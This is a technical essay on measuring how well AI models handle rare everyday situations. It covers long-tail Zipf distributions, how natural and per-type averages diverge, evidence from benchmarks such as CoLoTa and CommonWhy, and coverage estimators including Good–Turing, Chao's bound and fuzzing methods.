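A search for wrong answers will also find questions with a wrong or disputable answer key. Suppose 1% of a generator's questions are faulty, and models always disagree with the key on them. Faulty questions then make up about 5% of the apparent failures for a model that fails on 20% of the sound questions, but about two thirds for a better model that fails on only 0.5% of them. Checking apparent failures by hand therefore becomes more important as models improve.

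Sclar and colleagues had a person answer 100 questions about 12 of the selected plots, and the answers matched the key 99% of the time, so faulty keys can't explain why the models in the table got so many questions wrong. But after a language model rewrote the plots as natural prose, agreement on another 100 questions fell to 89%. Llama-3.1-70B scored 61% on the prose versions, so faulty items could account for more than a quarter of its errors. The researchers therefore tested models on the bare plots and used the prose only for training.

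A stricter check would sample only questions that the model got wrong and have several people answer them without seeing the answer key or the model's answer. The tester could then report what share of the failures their answers confirmed. ASIMOV-2.0's five raters provide a similar safeguard, but dropping the scenarios they disagreed on may remove real dangers that some people overlook. A model that noticed those dangers could be especially useful.

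People can agree on the answer to a question about a story and still find the story unrealistic. ExploreToM's plots can have up to 15 actions, and the characters don't necessarily have a reason for what they do. For example, someone may salt an apple, carry it to another room and leave. A tester can also ask people whether the events could plausibly happen, and report the model's failures on the plausible stories separately.

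## How a long tail of everyday situations distorts average scores

Most people see something unusual on most days, such as a neighbour drying a shoe with a hairdryer or a child wearing a saucepan as a helmet. Each such situation is rare, but there are so many different ones that together they make up a large share of everyday life. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*, and its rare types form the *long tail*. A single rare type barely affects an average over everyday occurrences, but it counts as much as any common type in an average over types. The same model can therefore get very different scores depending on which average is used.

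### Why new types keep appearing

Words have the best-known long tail. In a large collection of English text, the second most common word occurs roughly half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, a pattern called *Zipf's law*. Sentences have a much longer tail. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, attribute this to people constantly combining familiar words into sentences nobody has produced before.

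$P_N$ is the probability that, after $N$ observations, the next one belongs to a new type. The sample sizes at which $P_N$ is still above zero make up the *LNRE zone*, short for "large number of rare events". LeBrun and colleagues think that for natural language this zone probably extends to samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text available for training models. Inside the zone, counting is a poor way to estimate probabilities, because almost every possible English sentence has a count of zero. A sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke and a string of random half-words both have a count of zero, but any reader can see that the sentence is far more likely.

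Everyday situations are probably distributed like sentences, because they combine familiar people, objects, places and beliefs in new ways, though nobody has counted them. If so, a tester who collects 1,000 scenarios and then another 1,000 will find many new types in the second batch. The chance that the next scenario is of a new type, which statisticians call the missing mass, shrinks as the sample grows but stays above zero at any size a tester could practically collect.

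### A world of 10,000 situation types

A small constructed world makes the effect on scores easy to calculate. It has 10,000 situation types, ranked from the commonest to the rarest, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly. The $i$-th type has probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{9.79\,i}.$$

The number 9.79 is the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{10{,}000}$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The most common type, perhaps a cup standing on a table, accounts for 10.2% of all occurrences. The ten most common types account for 30%, and the hundred most common for 53%. The rarest type comes up about once in 98,000 occurrences, so a tester would need about 293,000 natural draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

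Now suppose that a model is right on exactly the 1,000 commonest types and wrong on all the others. Its expected score on a natural sample is

$$\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{1{,}000}}{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{10{,}000}} = \frac{7.485}{9.788} \approx 76\%.$$

If every type counts equally, the score is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. Suppose also that 100 of the types are high-stakes, one at every fiftieth rank from 5,050 to 10,000. The model scores 0% on those. They make up 0.14% of occurrences, so a sample of 1,000 natural draws would contain an average of 1.4 of them, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none.

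These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how many types of situation everyday life contains, and the answer would depend on how finely one divides them. The sharp cut-off at rank 1,000 keeps the arithmetic simple, but no real model handles every type up to that rank perfectly and fails on every type after it.

### What each average hides

A reader who sees only the 76% can't tell that the model fails on nine out of ten types. Even the most common type it gets wrong accounts for only about one in 9,800 occurrences, so a user could go a long time without encountering any particular failure. But together, the types it gets wrong make up almost a quarter of all occurrences.

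Progress in the tail is also hard to see. Fixing all 100 high-stakes types would raise the natural score by 0.14 percentage points, while a test with 1,000 scenarios has a 95% confidence interval of ±2.6 points. Once a model handles the ten or twenty most common types, doubling the number it handles adds about seven points to its natural score. Going from 5,000 types to 10,000 adds about the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but requires learning 5,000 new types instead of 1,000. Badhe and colleagues report that gains from larger models and more training data tend to be concentrated on frequent facts. A natural average may therefore rise from one model to the next while performance on rare types hardly changes.

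The uniform average has the opposite fault. Someone who asked the model about everything that happened in this world would get the right answer about three times in four, yet its score of 10% makes it look nearly useless. Uniform weights can also rank a less useful model above a more useful one. A second model that was right only on the 2,000 rarest types would score 20%, twice as much as the first, despite being wrong about 98% of what happens.

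The uniform score also depends on how the tester divides situations into types. Suppose the tester splits the most common type into 1,000 narrower types by kind of cup and table, and the model gets them all right. Its uniform score rises from 10% to 18%, but its natural score stays at 76% because the split doesn't change how often each situation occurs.

### Steeper and flatter tails

The gap between the two averages depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. We can generalize the example by making the probability of the $i$-th type proportional to $1/i^s$. Increasing the exponent $s$ concentrates the probability on a few types and makes the tail lighter. The table shows the effect of changing $s$ while keeping the same model and the same 100 high-stakes types.

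| | $s = 0.8$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of occurrences that belong to the commonest type | 3.7% | 10.2% | 20.8% |
| Natural score of the model | 57% | 76% | 90% |
| Uniform score of the model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| High-stakes scenarios in 1,000 natural draws, on average | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Types a model must handle, commonest first, to score 90% | 6,380 | 3,760 | 940 |

The model handles the same 1,000 types in every column, but its natural score ranges from 57% to 90%. A reader therefore can't infer from a natural score how many types a model handles without knowing how steep the distribution is. Steepness presumably varies from one person's life to another's. A night guard who watches one corridor has a steeper distribution than a paramedic, so the same model could score much higher on a sample of the guard's life.

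Measuring the exponent for a real population would be hard. A natural sample consists mostly of common types, so it contains little information about how frequencies fall around rank 5,000. A tester who fits a curve to the first few hundred ranks and extends it assumes that the tail has the same shape.

### Evidence from sentences and ciphers

The example also assumes that models do better on common types than on rare ones. Most of the evidence for this comes from text, where researchers can count or control frequencies.

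LeBrun and colleagues wanted to know how well language models estimate the probability of rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they created an artificial language in which every sentence has a known one. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and treated whatever it generated as the language. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sentence $x$, they calculated

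$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x),$$

where $p_L$ is the sentence's true probability and $p_M$ is the new model's estimate.

The models mostly gave the sentences too little probability, with larger errors for rarer sentences, and gave garbled sentences too much. With enough training, the error fell to about zero on the training sentences, both common and rare, but not on new ones. More training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The models were small by current standards. The experiment also measured probabilities, not answers, and a model can underestimate how often something happens and still predict correctly what will happen next.

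*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In many of them, a fixed rule determines the answer, so how common the answer is should make no difference. One task was to decode a message written by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare version.

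McCoy and colleagues attribute these effects to the way developers train language models, mainly to predict the next word of internet text. To find errors to study, they deliberately chose tasks that put models in unlikely situations. Both models they tested are also long out of date. The results are good evidence that frequency can affect accuracy even when the rule stays the same, but they don't measure how large the effect is for current models on ordinary questions.

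### Famous and obscure names

Two datasets apply the same idea to common-sense reasoning. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) took questions and claims from two older datasets, most of them about well-known people and places, and replaced the names with obscure ones from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one example, the original question is whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand met while both were president, and the new one is whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. To answer either, the model has to recall when each person held office and check whether the periods overlap.

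CoLoTa contains 3,300 items, half of them questions and half claims. All five language models were less accurate on the new items than on the originals, by 15 to 27 percentage points on the questions and 20 to 42 points on the claims. With two worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 dropped from 86% to 68% on the questions and from 93% to 73% on the claims. It still gave a definite answer to at least 94% of the new items, although it often lacked the facts to do so. Without worked examples, the share of its answers with valid reasoning from start to finish also fell, by 17 points on the questions.

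Besides changing the names, Toroghi and colleagues reworded many items and replaced vague claims with clearer ones. They made some items harder by adding a step, for instance by mentioning a person who was born in a city instead of naming the city. The older datasets had also been public since 2021, so the original questions may have been in the models' training data. Some of the drop may therefore be unrelated to how well known the people are.

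Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *CommonWhy*. They had GPT-5.1 propose general rules, for example that people don't need a visa for an event in a country that admits their country's citizens without one. They kept only the rules that two people independently judged valid, and filled them in with real names from Wikidata to produce 15,000 questions, such as why Katarina Barley, a German politician, wouldn't need a visa to watch a football final abroad. They split the questions into halves by how many facts Wikidata contains about the people and places involved, with both halves drawn from the same set of rules.

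| Model | Correct, well-known half | Correct, obscure half | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

With 7,500 questions in each half, each difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or more if a model tends to get all the questions from the same rule right or wrong together. The differences for o3 and DeepSeek could easily be due to chance. The differences for the other three probably aren't, but they are far smaller than the drops on CoLoTa.

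The better control is one likely reason. Another is that a "why" question states the conclusion, so a model that has no information about Katarina Barley can still infer that she has the right passport. The people in the two halves of CommonWhy may also differ less in fame than an American president and a local council member do. On balance, the two datasets suggest that unfamiliar names make models less accurate, by an amount that depends heavily on how much a question relies on facts about the person.

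A person's fame is only a rough proxy for how common a situation is. Nearly everyone that people deal with is obscure by Wikidata's standards. Anna is not famous, but looking for keys that someone has moved is an everyday event, whereas Barack Obama balancing a tray of eggs on his head would be rare. The questions in both datasets also require the model to know facts that a world-model scenario would normally supply, so the results are only indirect evidence that models would do worse on rare physical and social situations.

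### Rare combinations of familiar parts

If everyday understanding is a generative model, as many cognitive scientists think, a rare situation need not be difficult. A person who knows how containers work can tell where a rubber duck is after someone carries it upstairs in a teapot, even if they have never seen this happen. Many situations are rare only because several ordinary things coincide. Suppose three independent features each occur in one scene in 50, often enough to be familiar. All three occur together in only one scene in 125,000, which makes the combination rarer than the rarest type in the constructed world.

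In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in grammar. They tested 16 small language models that other researchers had trained on 10 million or 100 million words, so they knew how often each word appeared in each model's training data. The models had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. Some items tested meaning, for example that a boat sails on the sea and a cat sleeps on a mat. Others tested agreement, for example that a strategist "analyzes" but strategists "analyze".

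For the models trained on 100 million words, accuracy was 29 points lower for the rarest words than for the most frequent ones on the meaning items, but only 8 points lower on the agreement items. Agreement follows a rule that applies to almost any noun, so a model that has learned the rule needs very little information about the particular word. Algayres and colleagues note that the agreement items may be even easier than this, because language models split words into pieces. If the plural "s" is a piece of its own, a model can detect a mismatch without recognising the noun.

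Physical and social understanding probably has elements of both kinds. People look for any object where they last saw it, so a model that has learned this should do as well with a bassoon as with a bunch of keys. But predicting what happens to dry ice in a sealed bottle requires knowing that dry ice turns into gas as it warms. A model trained on few examples of dry ice may get this wrong, even if it reasons well about everything else in the scene.

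### Accuracy as a function of frequency

To measure how much rarity affects a model's accuracy, a tester should draw equal numbers of scenarios from several bands of frequency. In the constructed world, the bands could be ranks 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000 and 1,001 to 10,000. With 250 independent scenarios in each band, the standard error of each band's accuracy is at most 3.2 points. The simplest summary of the results is a slope, the number of percentage points that accuracy falls with each tenfold drop in frequency.

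The slope can show a difference between models that the average score does not. Suppose model A is right 95% of the time on the most common type and loses 15 points with each tenfold drop in frequency, which leaves it at 35% on the rarest. Model B is right 67% of the time on every type. Both score 67% at natural frequencies, so they would be expected to tie on a natural sample of any size. If every type counts equally, however, A scores 42% and B still scores 67%. On the 100 high-stakes types, A scores 37%.

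The two models probably also fail for different reasons. A steep curve like A's suggests that the model depends on having similar cases in its training data. One would expect a flat curve at 67%, like B's, from a model that has learned the general rules but applies them unreliably. Training on more examples of rare situations might help model A a good deal but do little for model B.

The tester must also decide whether to measure how often a situation occurs in life or how often it appears in text, since reporting bias makes the two differ. Recording both for each scenario may show which one correlates more closely with accuracy. The experiments on ciphers suggest it would be frequency in text.

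If accuracy falls as scenarios get rarer, that doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors, because rare scenarios may be harder for other reasons. For example, they may contain more objects or call for finer judgements, such as whether a delicately balanced tower will fall. The tester can check for this by giving the same scenarios to people. Suppose the model's accuracy falls from 95% in the most common band to 65% in the rarest, while people's falls from 96% to 88%. The rarest scenarios are evidently somewhat harder, which may explain about eight points of the model's drop. The other 22 points would then come from something that affects the model but not people. If people's accuracy fell as steeply as the model's, the result would be ambiguous, since people may depend on familiarity too.

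The comparison is fair only if the scenario supplies the facts it depends on. Few people know when Liau Hiok-hian was a council member, so their answers to that question would mostly measure general knowledge. CommonWhy doesn't include human scores for either half. The tester should also be careful with accuracies near 100% or chance, which have little room to rise or fall and can make a slope look flatter than it is.

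McCoy and colleagues also warn that tests designed for people may cover only the strengths that models share with them and miss weaknesses that only models have. For a person with pencil and paper, shifting letters by 12 places in the alphabet is no harder than shifting them by 13. But the shift by 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text, and GPT-4 did well on it and badly on the shift by 12. A tester who considered only what people find difficult would have no reason to try both.

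### When reweighting changes the ranking

Changing the weights can easily reverse the order of two models with different slopes, because each may be better than the other on some types. If model B were right 60% of the time instead of 67%, model A would score higher at natural frequencies (67% to 60%) but lower in an average over types (42% to 60%). The two models are equally accurate at about rank 215, with A better on more common types and B better on rarer ones.

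Models can also differ more in the tail. Among the LongTail-Swap models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and the worst on the meaning items was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most frequent. A sample of common cases may therefore make models look more alike than they are.

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reweighted the items of four benchmarks, including two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. They grouped items on which the same models tended to succeed or fail, then tried several weightings, including one that kept only the most typical item from each group and another that gave more weight to less typical items. Some models' rankings changed by as many as five places, on benchmarks with 8 to 14 models.

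They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights, and on three of the benchmarks a model's score could change by up to 10%. A change that large is unsurprising with so many sets. With about 1,200 items and an accuracy of 60%, random weights of this kind typically change a score by about 1.4 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 sets should shift it by about six points in either direction. On one benchmark, the top two models swapped places in about half of the trials, which mostly shows that they were nearly tied. The experiment shows that rankings can be fragile, but it doesn't show how natural frequencies would affect them, because none of the weights reflected how often anything happens in life.

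Rankings are more fragile when a few large components make up the score. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Giving the benchmarks random weights changed the leader 38% of the time. The model that leads under equal weights ranks only 441st on the mathematics benchmark. With so many models, there is often one close behind the leader that slightly different weights would favour.

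Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) found more stable rankings with *AcuityBench*. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell from a description of someone's symptoms how urgently that person needs care, from staying at home to going straight to the emergency department. Twelve models answered 527 clear cases from five sources. Average accuracy ranged from 60% on one source to 79% on another, partly because the mix of cases differed. In the easiest source, three quarters of the cases were emergencies, which the models rarely missed. But the order of the models stayed largely the same when the researchers left out sources or gave the four levels of urgency equal weight.

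One reason is that the models' scores were far apart, ranging from 53% to 85%. Moderate changes in the weights rarely reverse gaps that wide, as the bound by Sun and colleagues on mismatched distributions would suggest. The order is less secure among the models in second to sixth place, which are within about three points of one another.

Equal weights reduced the share of emergencies only from about 50% to 25%, and emergencies are presumably much rarer than that among all the complaints people have. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about one point higher than GPT-5-mini overall, but it rates 18% of the cases as more urgent than they are, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5-mini. A model can make this mistake only when a case is not an emergency, so GPT-5-mini would probably score higher on a sample in which most complaints are harmless.

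## Estimating coverage from a sample of scenarios

When testers say that a test covers everyday situations, some mean that it contains most types of situation, and others mean that the model gets most types right. These differ because a model may fail on many types that the test includes and handle many that it leaves out. Below, a test has *reached* a type if it contains at least one scenario of that type, and a model has *mastered* a type if it answers such scenarios correctly.

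Both claims also depend on how coverage is measured. *Mass coverage* is the share of real-world occurrences, *type coverage* is the share of distinct situation types, and *volume coverage* is the share of a generator's parameter space. For example, a generator might stack one block on another of the same size, with the overhang drawn uniformly between zero and the block's full width. The stacks fall into three types: clearly stable, clearly unstable, and close calls, where the overhang is between 45% and 55% of the width. Close calls are one of the three types and 10% of the volume, but perhaps only 1% of the stacks in real kitchens. A model that fails only on close calls would then have 67% type coverage, 90% volume coverage and 99% mass coverage.

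| | Share the test has reached | Share the model has mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Natural draws, with the Good–Turing estimate explained below | Natural draws: the share of correct answers |
| Types | Any draws, if the tester has a complete list of types; otherwise natural draws give only a rough upper limit | Equal numbers of draws from every type: the share of correct answers |
| Volume | Any draws, counted over cells that the tester defines | Uniform draws over the parameters: the share of correct answers |

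Estimating covered volume requires dividing the scenario space into cells, because a finite set of scenarios is a set of points, and points have no volume. The maximum gap of Sun and colleagues avoids cells by measuring the longest empty stretch, but it works only along a single scale. Stakes-weighted scores and searches for failures estimate none of the three.

A model may guess correctly, so a single correct answer doesn't show that it has mastered a type of scenario. This matters little for an average over many types, except that guessing raises the average, as it would any score. But a tester who wants to list the types a model has mastered needs several scenarios of each.

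### What the types seen once reveal

A tester with a natural sample can estimate what share of real situations belong to types missing from the sample, even without knowing what those types are. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

Take a sample of $n$ independent natural draws and set one of them aside. The other $n-1$ are still a natural sample, and the one set aside is a fresh scenario from the same source. It is of a new type exactly when no other draw shares its type. Repeat this for every draw, and the number that turn out to be new is the number of types seen exactly once, $f_1$. The share of new ones therefore estimates the missing mass:

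$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The algebra gives the same result. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of seeing it exactly once is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad\text{while}\qquad E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n}.$$

The two differ only by one factor of $1-p_i$, which is close to 1 for the rare types that make up most of the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reviews the proven properties of this *Good–Turing estimate*. The estimate is too high by at most $2/(n+1)$ on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the distribution.

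The world of 10,000 situation types with Zipf frequencies shows what the estimate can do. The table gives the average results for three samples.

| | 1,000 natural draws | 10,000 natural draws | 1,000 uniform draws over types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types reached | 512 | 2,814 | 952 |
| Type coverage | 5.1% | 28% | 9.5% |
| Types seen exactly once | 410 | 1,843 | 905 |
| Mass coverage | 59% | 82% | 9.5% |

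After 1,000 natural draws, the Good–Turing estimate is 410 in 1,000, so about 41% of naturally occurring scenarios are of types that the test never contained. The true figure is also 41%, though an estimate from a single sample is typically off by about two percentage points.

The uniform sample includes almost twice as many types but covers a much smaller share of the situations that occur in life. Its mass coverage averages 9.5%, but it is about 19% if the sample includes the most common type (the cup on the table) and about 8.5% otherwise.

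### How a small sample can measure a large world

The model in this world is right on the 1,000 most common scenario types and wrong on the rest, so it is right on 76% of the probability mass. We can divide the total mass into four parts, according to whether the model is right on a type and whether a sample of 1,000 natural draws includes that type.

| Share of life | Model right | Model wrong |
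|---|---|---|
| Types the test reached | 58.1% | 0.9% |
| Types the test did not reach | 18.4% | 22.6% |

Almost all of the model's failures are on types of scenario that the test never contained, but the test still gives a score of about 76% because the failures in the sample represent the rest. About 235 of the 1,000 draws are failures, and they belong to about 231 different types, so nearly every failure is the only one of its type. A list of those types would barely help predict which scenario the model will fail on next, but the number of failures gives an accurate estimate of how often it will fail.

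Counting types instead of draws gives a misleading figure. Of the 512 types in the sample, the model is right on about 281, or 55%. The 55% estimates neither the share of occurrences the model has mastered (76%) nor the share of types (10%), because a natural sample is more likely to include common types than rare ones.

### Independent draws from the natural distribution

The argument for the Good–Turing estimate works only if the scenario set aside is representative of the next one met in real life. When scenarios are drawn from a distribution $q$, the ratio $f_1/n$ estimates the chance that the next draw from $q$ will be of a new type. A tester who draws 1,000 scenarios evenly from the 100 most common types will see nearly all of those types several times. The estimate will then be close to zero, although 47% of real scenarios fall outside those types. A sampling frame that leaves situations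 out causes the same underestimate.

For the uniform sample in the table, the estimate is 905 in 1,000, or about 90%. This matches the average natural missing mass because uniform draws are equally likely to miss every type, common or rare. In any one sample, the natural mass reached can still be far from the average.

Dependence between draws also causes errors. If one participant in a diary study has a dripping tap, it may appear in seven of her 35 reports and in nobody else's. The type then doesn't count toward $f_1$, although the study would have missed it without her. Many such cases would make the estimate too low for the population. The remedy is to set aside one participant at a time instead of one draw, and to count the share of that participant's scenarios whose types no other participant reported.

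The opposite error occurs when one scenario belongs to several types, as a long kitchen scene might include both a spill and a false belief. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, study this problem in software, where one run of a program passes through many pieces of code. In their example, 100 runs leave 1,021 pieces of code that only one run has reached, so the Good–Turing formula gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, and the three they find give an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was about a fifth of the Good–Turing formula's. A tester with long scenarios can likewise count those that contain at least one type found in no other scenario.

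### Chao's lower bound on the number of types

Type coverage requires the total number of types, which a natural sample doesn't reveal. Anne Chao's estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest, gives a lower bound. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought it into software testing. It uses $f_1$, the number of types seen twice ($f_2$) and the number of types seen at all ($S_n$):

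$$\hat S = S_n + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}.$$

To see where it comes from, write $\lambda_i = n p_i$ for the average number of times type $i$ appears. With rare types and many draws, the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are very nearly

$$f_0 = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad f_1 = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad f_2 = \sum_i \tfrac12 \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

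The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is $\left(\sum_i a_i b_i\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i b_i^2\right)$. Setting $a_i^2 = e^{-\lambda_i}$ and $b_i^2 = \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$ gives $f_1^2 \le f_0 \cdot 2 f_2$, so the number of unseen types $f_0$ is at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. The two sides are equal only if all types are equally common.

In the running example, 1,000 natural draws contain about 51 types exactly twice. The bound is therefore about

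$$512 + \frac{410^2}{2 \times 50.6} \approx 2{,}200,$$

against a true 10,000. A tester who mistook the bound for the total would report a type coverage of 24% instead of 5%. Ten times as many draws raise the bound to about 6,500. With 1,000 uniform draws the formula gives almost exactly 10,000, because all types are then equally common. But a tester who can draw uniformly over types usually has a list of them and can simply count.

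### Why unseen mass is easier than unseen types

If a million extremely rare types with a combined probability of 0.1% were added to this world, the missing mass would change by about a tenth of a percentage point, while the number of types would rise from 10,000 to 1,010,000. More than a third of all samples of 1,000 draws would contain none of the new types. Those samples would look just like samples from the old world, so no formula could use them to detect the difference.

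Missing mass avoids this problem because it weights each type by its probability. A single type rare enough to be missed adds little to the missing mass. Many such types can add up to a lot, but then some of them appear in the sample once.

Predicting how many new types a somewhat larger sample would contain is a more modest task. If the tester takes $t$ times as many additional draws, the expected number of new types is

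$$\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-t\lambda_i}\right) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots,$$

where $f_3$ is the number of types seen three times, and so on. For a second batch of 1,000 natural draws, $t=1$ and the sum is $410 - 51 + 17 - 9 + \dots$, or about 371. That is indeed how many new types the second batch would contain on average. For a hundred times as many draws, the first three terms are about 41,000, 506,000 and 17 million. One extra type seen three times would then change the answer by a million, so the formula is useless without some way of damping the later terms.

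### How many theorems do language models know?

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a damped version to language models to estimate how much a model could produce beyond what it had already produced. In their method, KnowSum, the tester asks a model the same question many times, discards wrong answers, and merges different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras". The tester then counts how many items came up once, twice and so on, and estimates how many new items would appear with further questions.

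Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. GPT-3.5 produced 868 different theorems and GPT-4o produced 702. Adding the estimated number of unseen theorems reversed the order, giving totals of 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. The largest total was 1,706, for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues write that the models' output in these experiments typically covers only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but for theorems the share ranged from 19% to 84% and was above 50% for seven of the nine models.

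The researchers estimated these totals for a hundred times as many answers as they collected. They tested the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were very accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest. Böhme notes that ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

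The longer extrapolation seems to have failed, because some estimated totals were larger for a category than for a broader category that contains it. For Mistral 7B, the estimate was 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of any kind. This can happen because of the damping. With the first eight terms and $t=100$, each item seen once adds about 8 to the estimate and each item seen twice subtracts about 26, so small changes in the counts can shift the total a lot. On the running example, the same formula gives about 2,850 types, while about 8,600 would have appeared.

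The answers also weren't independent, since a model that lists 20 theorems at once will tend not to repeat itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it. It remains uncertain whether GPT-4o knew more theorems than GPT-3.5. Still, the experiment shows that the number of distinct items a model produces can be a poor guide to how many it could produce.

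### What adaptive search does to the estimate

Böhme proposed treating software testing like species discovery. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Each input is like a caught animal, and its path through the code is its species. An input that causes a new kind of crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input is a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new kind of crash.

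Böhme's example is a fuzzer called AFL, running on a program that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had come up once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million, and Chao's formula gave a total of about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours, AFL had found about 5,100 paths, and Chao's formula gave a total of only about 5,200. By the end of a week, AFL had found 5,392, and new ones had almost stopped appearing. Chao's estimate therefore seems to have been nearly 1,000 too high at 12 hours, and it was too low at 24.

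AFL doesn't draw its inputs independently. It keeps inputs that reached new code and makes small changes to them, so each discovery alters what it tries next. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimators still performed well. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for purely random testing greatly underestimate the remaining risk because of what they call *adaptive bias*. The search gets better at finding any particular error as it goes on, but the estimate averages over the whole run, including early inputs that had little chance of finding it. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

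Correcting for adaptive bias is difficult. In the later experiments by Lee and Böhme, one estimator designed for this kind of search was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, while two others were typically too high by factors of about 30 and 70. Another proposal is to wait until the number of paths seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, because feedback should have little effect by then. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, have published a plan to test this idea but no results yet. Even with purely random sampling, reaching that point in the running example would take about 126,000 natural draws.

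A program such as ExploreToM, which extends the stories a model does badly on, changes its sampling in the same way. If it finds no new kind of failure in its last 200 stories, the model may have few weaknesses left, or the search may be stuck among similar stories. The tester can't tell which from the number of failure types seen only once. The tester can avoid this problem by using the search only to find failures and making the estimates from a separate random sample.

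### Every pair of values at least once

A tester with a generator can aim for *pairwise coverage*, which requires no statistics. It means that for any two parameters, every combination of their values occurs in at least one scenario. Three parameters with two values each have eight complete combinations, but four scenarios are enough to cover every pair.

| Scenario | Does Anna see the move? | New place of the keys | Question |
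|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | On a hook | What does she believe? |
| 2 | Yes | In a closed box | Where will she look? |
| 3 | No | On a hook | Where will she look? |
| 4 | No | In a closed box | What does she believe? |

Each of the 12 pairs of values occurs exactly once. If a model always fails when Anna misses the move and the question is where she will look, it will fail scenario 3. But a model that fails only when the box is also closed will pass all four scenarios, because none of them contains that triple. To cover all triples, the tester here needs all eight combinations.

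*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes driving conditions by weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, with two values each. This makes 32 combinations, but six well-chosen scenarios cover all 40 pairs of values from different parameters. The saving grows with the number of parameters.

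Random draws also achieve good coverage when there are enough of them. For a generator with ten parameters of five values each, 1,000 uniform draws will almost certainly cover all 1,125 pairs of values. On average, they will also cover all but about five of the 15,000 triples and about 80% of the 131,250 sets of four values, but only about one in 10,000 of the nearly ten million complete combinations. The coverage of a test depends on how many parameters are considered together, so a claim of "complete coverage" is meaningless unless the tester states that number.

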